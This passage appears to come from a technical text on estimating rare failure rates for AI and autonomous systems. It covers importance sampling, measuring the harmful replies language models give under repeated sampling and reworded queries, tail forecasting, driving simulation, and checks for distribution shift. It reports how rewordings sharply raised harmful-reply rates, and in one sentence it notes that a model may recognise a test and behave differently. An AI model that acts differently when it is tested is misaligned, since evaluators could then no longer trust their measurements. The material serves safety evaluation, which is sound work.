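Suppose an altered scheme makes every failure 1,000 times as likely. Failures then make up 10% of the sample, and each has a weight of 0.001. The evaluator can expect 90 failures among 900 cases, which give an estimate of 90 × 0.001 / 900, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 900)), which is again 10%. Both tests contain roughly the same number of failures, so the saving comes from running far fewer cases that pass.

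The best possible sampling scheme would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in operation. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so evaluators could calculate it exactly from a single case. Building this scheme would require already knowing which cases fail and how common they are, so evaluators try to approximate it.

### Checking the weights

The weights usually vary, and an estimate that rests on a few large ones is unreliable. The effective sample size measures this:

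effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 90 failures have equal weights, the effective sample size is 90. Now suppose 89 failures have a weight of 0.0005 each and one has a weight of 0.0455. The weights still add up to 0.09, so the estimate is unchanged, but half of it now comes from one case. The effective sample size falls to 3.9, and the relative error, which is √(1/effective sample size − 1/n), rises from 10% to 51%.

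The evaluator should calculate this figure for the failures alone. Across all 900 cases in the first example, the formula gives 810, because the 810 cases that passed have equal weights of about 1.11. A sample of 810 ordinary cases would contain no failures 92% of the time, so the overall figure can be falsely reassuring.

A second check is to average the weights of all the cases, including those that passed. The average should be close to 1 if the altered scheme can produce every case that occurs in operation. An average far from 1 is a sign that the recorded probabilities are wrong or that the scheme rarely produces some kind of case that is common in operation.

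### Failures that the altered scheme misses

Neither check detects the most dangerous error, which is missing one kind of failure entirely. Suppose a simulated car crashes in 1 of every 10,000 drives. Half the crashes happen when another car cuts in and half when a car ahead brakes suddenly. The altered scheme makes cut-in crashes 10% of the sample but never produces a braking crash.

Each cut-in crash has a weight of 0.0005, so 90 crashes in 900 drives give an estimate of 0.5 in 10,000. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 in 10,000, which excludes the true rate of 1 in 10,000. More drives would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The usual diagnostics don't make the error apparent, because the effective sample size of 90 looks adequate and the missing crashes lower the average weight by only 0.00005.

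A scheme that reaches the braking crashes very rarely is hardly better, even though its estimates are correct on average. If one in a million of its drives is a braking crash, each such crash has a weight of 50. About 99.9% of tests with 900 drives contain no braking crashes and give an estimate of half the true rate. In the other 0.1%, a single braking crash raises the estimate to about 5.6%, more than 500 times the true rate. An evaluator who runs only one test can't rely on these errors cancelling out, because that takes a very large number of tests.

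Drawing a tenth of the cases from the operational distribution prevents such extreme weights by capping every weight at 10. The missing failures are still hard to find, because ninety ordinary drives have less than a 0.5% chance of including a braking crash. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need 60,000 ordinary drives without a braking crash to show that such crashes occur in at most 0.5 of every 10,000 drives.

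If the altered scheme reaches no failures, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens when evaluators search for inputs that trigger a very rare output. The paper instead uses multilevel splitting, which approaches the failure in stages. The method needs a score for how close each case comes to failing, such as the smallest gap between two cars. The evaluator runs 1,000 cases, keeps the tenth that came closest to failing, generates 1,000 new cases at least that close, and repeats.

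If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, the method can estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate with 6,000 cases. Under ideal conditions, the relative error is about 23%, and ordinary testing would need about 19 million cases to match it. But the method can miss failures that give no warning. For example, a car may keep a wide gap throughout the drive, then crash when its camera suddenly stops working.

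Parulekar and Liu applied the method to the internal states of very small language models with one to four layers. They sampled these states from a fitted approximation, so any error in the approximation affects the estimate. Their method was usually more accurate than the strongest earlier one when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it was better when underestimates counted as much worse. Underestimates are often much worse before a release, because they may put a dangerous system into use, while overestimates may lead to unnecessary work.

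### Asking a language model the same thing many times

Language models usually generate replies partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave 313 harmful queries to five publicly downloadable models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first generated one reply per query by picking the most likely word or part of a word at each step. They then drew 10,000 random replies per query and used another language model to judge which were harmful.

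| Model | Queries with a harmful reply, one reply each | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of percentages is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model had never produced one. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge did better than that, because it flagged replies to only 17.9% of queries, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of at most about 2 in 100,000. If the rate was similar for the other models, false alarms explain only a small part of their much higher figures.

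*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describes a similar test of four other models on about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk. With three replies per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. With up to 100 replies per prompt, every model had some failures, and fewer prompts were free of failures.

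This second result would occur even if the first test had measured the failure rate perfectly. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 97% chance of passing three times in a row, but a 37% chance of passing 100 times in a row. Testing more replies per prompt helps identify which prompts sometimes fail, but it does not raise the expected failure rate per reply.

The same study borrows an idea from electronics testing, in which engineers heat components to make them fail sooner. It raised the models' temperature, which makes their replies more random. The failure rate of the model used for calibration rose from 5.5% at a temperature of 0 to 7.6% at 1. But GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, so a higher temperature is not always a harsher test. A failure rate measured at one temperature also applies only to that temperature, unless the evaluator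 weights the replies by their density ratios.

The definition of failure affected comparisons between models too. At a temperature of 0, GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6.1% of replies. Gemma 3N almost never did, but it failed to refuse in 14.1% of its replies. Gemma's disadvantage therefore shrinks if gibberish counts as a failure.

### Estimating the rate with an altered model

Drawing 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They created a version of each model that was more likely to produce harmful output and drew replies from it. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word.

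Small differences between the two models' probabilities multiply over the steps of a reply. If the probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 500 steps, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 145. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but makes the weights more variable. Angell and colleagues therefore compared settings on a tenth of the queries and chose the one they expected to give the most stable estimates. They also mixed the altered model with the original so that it could still produce every reply the original could.

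With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models on sets of 20 harmless but leading questions, measuring how often the models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for rarer behaviours.

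The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If a query's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a reference test of 10,000 ordinary replies has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and Angell and colleagues excluded queries with no observed failures from the comparison. The average rate in the remaining tests would be about 1.6 in 10,000, so even a perfect estimate would appear too low. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), the reference test is more useful, but its 95% interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are far too small for any ordinary test to confirm.

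In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by choosing events whose true rates they could establish independently. They tested a later form of importance sampling on more than 300 such events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the altered model. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on the smaller of two models, 95% of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. This is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million.

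Yang and colleagues used the effective sample size to detect unstable weights while building the altered model. They warn that an altered model may concentrate on failures that are easy to find and neglect others that contribute substantially to the failure rate. As in the driving example, a low estimate could then mean either that the original model is safe or that the altered one fails in different ways.

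Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator who can only send queries and read replies cannot use them in their present form.

### How rewording changes the rate

A failure rate estimated for one query applies only to that wording. Angell and colleagues asked another language model to reword 309 of the harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to produce harmful replies. The estimated rate of harmful replies often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one query had an estimated rate of about one in a million, but its most harmful rewording had a rate of 19%.

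Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, so Angell and colleagues checked it with ordinary samples. They drew 100 replies to each of 100 original queries and 100 to each query's rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewordings, the share of queries that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

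Operational risk is an average over the wordings people use. If 1 user in 1,000 chooses a wording that fails 19% of the time and the rest choose one that fails once in a million times, the overall failure rate is about 1.9 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the rare wording, so an evaluator who tested only the common one would report a rate nearly 200 times too low.

Failure rates measured on many queries can also help predict the highest failure rate in a larger set. If a share F of queries have failure rates at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded queries to make such predictions for the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same original query appeared in both groups. Predictions for entirely new requests would probably be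 less accurate.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The formula requires estimating how many queries exceed the threshold, which is difficult if none of the tested queries did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this number by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in the test.

For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a reply to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even about queries that have never produced a failure in the test. They then convert it into a score:

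score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. For the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume a straight-line relation:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer queries. The assumption that the line stays straight comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. A straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give reasons for expecting that pattern here, but the theory does not guarantee it.

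For example, suppose that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The last two rows extend the line.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 |

The score rises by about 0.41 each time the share falls tenfold. A developer who saw no failures in the test could therefore forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries in real use would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

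Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries receives one reply:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no query is especially risky, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

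Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. For two versions of Claude and the base models behind them, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the tail fit, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are average differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

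| Quantity | Error of the tail fit | Error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit is clearly better, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the tail fit's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

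The tail fit underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a perfect forecast of the 1-in-n level would be below the highest of n elicitation probabilities about 63% of the time. The tail fit's 34% therefore suggests that it usually overestimates that level, which is the safer error for a release decision.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes only one pass through the model. That probability can be much lower than the chance of a harmful reply in any wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked each for a keyword. They included only substances for which every query in a first sample of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5. They drew 100 replies per query, or 500 where failures were rare. The average error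 in the worst-query risk was only 0.17. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples such measurements need, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries. If users later make a new kind of request, or attackers adapt their queries to the model, the line fitted to the old queries may not apply. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion must extrapolate by six. The ten highest scores also vary between tests, and the published method gives no margin of error for this.

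### Accelerated driving simulation

Simulated traffic suits importance sampling well, because the simulator's designers know the probability of everything the other cars do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with simulated cars that imitate recorded human driving, then trained a neural network to choose when one of these cars might make a dangerous move. At each step, the simulator divides the move's probability in natural traffic by its probability in the altered traffic. The product of these ratios is the weight of the whole drive.

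On a simulated two-lane motorway, the automated car crashed in about 1 of every 6.3 million 400-metre drives in natural traffic, compared with about 1 of every 310 in altered traffic. To get a 90% interval extending no more than 30% either side of the estimate, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives in natural traffic but an average of only 91,000 in altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

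If the crashes had been weighted equally, about 9,400 drives would have been enough, rather than 91,000. The chosen precision requires about (1.645/0.3)², or 30, equally weighted crashes. At the altered crash rate, 91,000 drives contain about 290 crashes, so the effective sample size was about a tenth of the number of crashes.

One version of the training method made crashes more frequent but underestimated the true simulated crash rate. Feng and colleagues could recognise the error because they had also run more than 200 million natural drives. An evaluator who uses importance sampling to avoid running that many drives can't check the estimate this way.

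They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it responded to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary tests would have required more than 20 million drives on each.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads. If simulated drivers cut in front of the test vehicle half as often as real drivers do, and every crash follows a cut-in, the estimate will approach half the real rate, no matter how many drives the evaluator runs. The study also covered only the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles, not conditions such as weather. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence.

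Later work tries to bring simulated rates closer to real ones. *TeraSim* (2025) rejects crash rates from predefined scenarios because the scenarios do not occur in realistic proportions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses weighted drives in traffic whose crash rates and types the researchers compared with real ones. A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), notes that dangerous events are so rare in recorded driving that their simulated frequency may still be wrong. It adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes matches real statistics.

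The adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This is reasonable if one error is enough to cause a crash. But if a crash requires two drivers to make the same error independently, doubling the error's frequency would quadruple the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that simulated drivers may react unrealistically to a car that does something odd, and matching past crash statistics does not rule this out.

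An evaluator can compare the simulator with road tests before relying on it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The evaluator accepts the simulator if its rate is within 2 percentage points of the road rate, with 95% confidence. The simulator's first version fails, but an improved version has 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and passes. The evaluator then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points.

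That standard error covers only chance variation in the simulator. The check allowed a difference of up to 2 points, so the real rate could be as high as about 4.8%. For crashes that occur once in millions of drives, a tolerance of 2 points would be useless, and a direct check at a suitable tolerance would take as many road miles as the simulation was supposed to save. Evaluators can check near misses more easily, but then they have to assume that a simulator with realistic near misses also has realistic crashes.

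### When a search finds failures but gives no rate

Developers often look for rare failures by searching for inputs that cause them. A program may try thousands of variations on a prompt or a traffic scene and keep those that come closest to a failure. This can reveal serious faults quickly. But as with hand-written hard cases, nobody knows how likely each input was to enter the test, so the evaluator cannot calculate the density ratios needed to weight the failures.

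A search for failures that finds none does not put an upper bound on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that the search may examine the wrong kind of input or stop before it finds the worst one. Yang and colleagues add that an input known to cause a failure may do so only rarely, because the model's replies vary.

Search results can help an evaluator decide which cases to sample more often. If a search shows that a car often crashes when another vehicle cuts in during heavy braking, the evaluator can make that combination more common in the simulator. The evaluator must then draw new cases at random from the altered simulator and weight them to correct for the change, without counting the crashes that the search found.

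A search for failures can measure a failure rate directly if the users are attackers who search the same way. The unit of use is then one attack with a stated method and number of attempts. If 3 of 100 independent attacks succeed, the measured failure rate is 3% per attack, and the usual confidence bounds apply. This rate does not apply to attackers who use a better method or make more attempts.

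## Checking whether the test cases match actual use

A bound computed from test results applies to real use only if the test cases resemble real cases. An evaluator can compare test inputs with real ones once the system is on trial or if logs from an older system are available. Four of the checks described here need only the inputs, which are usually easy to collect. The fifth also needs correct answers for a random sample of real cases, and it is the only one that measures failures directly.

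### Comparing scenarios and single features

The simplest check is to sort the test inputs and a sample of inputs from actual use into the same scenarios and compare the counts. This requires a scenario label for every input, but not the correct answer. A chi-squared test then gives the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much.

A significance test shows how clear a difference is, not how much it matters. Suppose night images make up 5.0% of 100,000 test images and 5.3% of 100,000 operational ones. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the system fails on 1% of day images and 10% of night images, the change adds less than 0.03 percentage points to its failure rate. Now suppose there are only 100 test images and 100 operational ones, with 5 night images in the first group and 12 in the second.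 This difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, yet a real change of that size would raise the failure rate from 1.45% to about 2.1%. Multiplying a range of plausible differences in shares by the difference in failure rates is more useful than only reporting whether the difference is significant.

Counting scenarios misses changes within a scenario, such as wet nights replacing clear ones. Comparing individual features, such as an image's brightness or a patient's age, can reveal some of these changes. For each value of a feature, the evaluator finds the share of test inputs at or below that value and the share of operational inputs at or below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If 50 features are tested, keeping the chance of any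 false alarm within 5% by the union bound limits each test to a 0.1% chance, which raises the required gap to about 9 points.

A test set can match actual use on every individual feature but differ in how those features combine. Suppose that half of the test images are taken at night, half show rain, and rain is equally common by day and night. In operation, half of the images are still taken at night and half still show rain, but it rains only at night. A system that fails on 20% of rainy night images and on nothing else has a failure rate of 5% in the test and 10% in operation. Comparing the features one at a time would not show any difference between the test set and actual use.

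### Comparing whole inputs

A domain classifier, which is trained to tell test inputs from operational ones, can detect such combinations. The evaluator trains it on half of each set and tries it on the other half. If the two sets come from the same distribution, it should be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 held-out inputs, guessing would exceed about 52.6% accuracy only 5% of the time. In the original road-image example, with 5% night images in the test and 40% in operation, a classifier that guesses "operation" for every night image and "test" for every day image would be right 67.5% of the time.

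A classifier trained to distinguish test inputs from operational ones can be highly accurate even when the difference between them doesn't matter. For example, if all the test images are in one file format and the operational images are in another, the classifier may separate them by format alone. The evaluator should therefore look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as operational. A language model being evaluated may also be able to distinguish a test from real use, and may behave differently as a result.

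Kernel two-sample tests replace the classifier with a measure of similarity between two inputs. The best-known version calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the test set + average similarity within the operational set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose 95% of the road images in the test set and 60% of those in operation were taken by day, and the rest at night. Two images have a similarity of 1 if both were taken by day or both at night, and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for two random test images, 0.52 for two operational images, and 0.59 for one of each. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or 0.905 + 0.52 − 1.18 = 0.245. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. To check whether a measured value could be due to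 chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the labels "test" and "operation" among the images and counts how often the recalculated MMD² is at least as large.

Kernel tests need no labels or training, but they miss any difference that the similarity measure does not capture, so this one would not detect fog. They also compare every pair of inputs, so ten times as many inputs take about a hundred times as much computation.

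### How many inputs the detectors need

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects. They altered the images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class, and varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. The table shows how often each method detected a shift at the 5% significance level.

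| Method | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature tests on the image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Single-feature tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on the predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |

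For the best method, Rabanser and colleagues took the ten class probabilities that the classifier under test gives each image and used them as features. An evaluator can do the same with any classifier that reports probabilities. The domain classifier did badly on small samples, probably in part because it uses half of each sample for training.

These percentages are averages over a particular set of alterations, so they are not estimates of how often a method would detect a shift in a hospital or on a road. Results varied widely between alterations. With 10,000 inputs, the best method always detected strong noise but weak noise only 10% of the time. Shifts that affected fewer images were also harder to detect. With 1,000 inputs, it detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

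Later work has questioned how sensitive detectors of this general kind are. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that methods based on distances between a network's internal representations detect obvious outliers but have trouble detecting subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images. Such changes can make a model less accurate without setting off an alarm.

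### Harmless shifts and missed ones

Some shifts are real but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their methods detected the shift, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found an apparently harmless shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

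One suggested way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones is to label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to operation and check how well the system handles them. This takes few labels, but it does not give the operational failure rate. In the road-image example, these inputs would all be night images, and the system would fail on about 10% of them, compared with 4.6% of all operational images.

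A shift can do serious damage even if no detector finds it. Suppose fog makes up 1% of use, never appears in the test set, and always causes a failure, adding one percentage point to the failure rate. Even a domain classifier that recognised every foggy image would be right only 50.5% of the time, and a standard statistical test would need at least about 27,000 held-out inputs to distinguish this from guessing. An evaluator who had thought to count foggy images would need far fewer, since 10 in 1,000 operational images and none in 1,000 test images is already a clear difference. The unseen mass indicates that such categories may exist, but it does not identify them.

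### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a changed relation

Suppose a company uses a model to remove prohibited posts, then bans a kind of post that makes up 2% of the total. Users keep writing the same kinds of posts, and the model keeps making the same decisions. If the model was leaving the newly banned posts up, its failure rate rises by 2 percentage points when the ban takes effect. None of the four checks on inputs would detect this increase.

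Any test that uses only the inputs has this limitation, including one based on the model's own predictions or probabilities, since those are also calculated from the inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from them by the same procedure, even if the correct answers have changed. Collecting more inputs or using a better detector therefore cannot reveal such a change.

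### Labelling a random sample of real use

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of operational cases, find the correct answer for each, and compare the failure rate with the one from the test. If a system failed on 20 of 1,000 test cases (2%) and 24 of 400 operational cases (6%), the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.5. The sample reflects changes in the inputs and in how they relate to the outcomes, including changes nobody thought to look for. It also estimates the operational failure rate directly, so the usual confidence bounds apply.

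This check misses small changes in rare failures. An evaluator needs about 23,500 labelled cases from the test and as many from operation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The input checks remain useful because they can cover far more cases and suggest where to look.

Correct answers can be hard to get. A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it makes the loan, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of applicants. The system can also influence the outcomes people use to judge it, as has happened with hospital alerts.

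### ImageNet: a match that needed a second measurement

The rebuilt ImageNet test sets show how sensitive a result can be to details few evaluators would check. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Each set used a different selection rule, based on the share of online workers who had said an image showed the named object.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who chose each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
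|---|---|---|
| To match the shares for the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with shares of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same source, but average accuracy on them differs by 14 points. The drop described earlier occurred on the first set. Recht and colleagues attributed it to small differences in how people had selected the images.

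Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to the matching itself. In the first measurement, the average shares had been 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, so the new set looked slightly easier. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the shares were 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder.

The first measurement could not reveal the problem because Recht and colleagues had used it to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. Only new flips would distinguish the chosen coins from two-headed ones. In a simplified model, they show that matching on the answers of n workers gives a mixture of the intended distribution, with weight n/(n + c), and the original pool, where c depends on the distributions.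 If c is 4, the intended distribution has a weight of 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty. The same problem could affect anyone who matches test prompts to real ones by a noisy difficulty score. They need to score the chosen prompts again to check the match.

Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the weakest model's from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model lost much less accuracy, but its failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's not quite doubled. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test was still a good guide to which model was best, though not to how often it would fail.

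### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

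*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments, cites earlier findings that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard settings and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, the model would alert on about 18% of the Michigan hospitalisations.

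Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan study's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Testing a model on the same patients can therefore give different results under Epic's definition and the study's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that another model's performance across 198,494 encounters also varied substantially between three common definitions.

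Other hospitals also found lower figures than Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, and the lowest is slightly worse than guessing.

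In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data from the period just after each system adopted it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
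|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

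Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, so its tests understated the AUC at two sites and did not overstate it much at any site. The older version did worse on the same encounters, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used it.

An average over the four sites would still be a poor guide to performance at any one of them. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 identifies only 60% of sepsis cases, so a similar hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60%. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model recognises sepsis better when patients already have it on arrival than when it develops in hospital. The two sites with the most emergency-department cases had the highest AUCs, which is consistent with this, but four sites are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

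The 60% also depends on which patients the study excluded. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them received a useful warning, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The labels may also have inflated the model's measured performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert could prompt those orders and so turn what would have been a false alarm into a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the older version, so the comparison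 cannot show what the rates would have been without alerts.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

A change in the mix of cases under a single label can also change the failure rate. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, points out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different, including solid and subsolid ones. The study found that performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subgroups that the labels did not distinguish.

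Suppose a model misses 5% of solid tumours and 25% of subsolid ones. If 10% of the cancers in the test set are subsolid, the model misses 7% of cancers overall. In a clinic where 40% are subsolid, it misses 13%. If lung cancer is equally common in the test set and the clinic, comparing only the frequency of each diagnosis would not reveal this difference in tumour types.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to find such subgroups. In schema completion, experts add finer labels to the test cases, which works for subgroups they can name in advance. In error auditing, someone looks through the failures for shared features. Algorithmic measurement automatically clusters similar cases and compares the clusters' failure rates.

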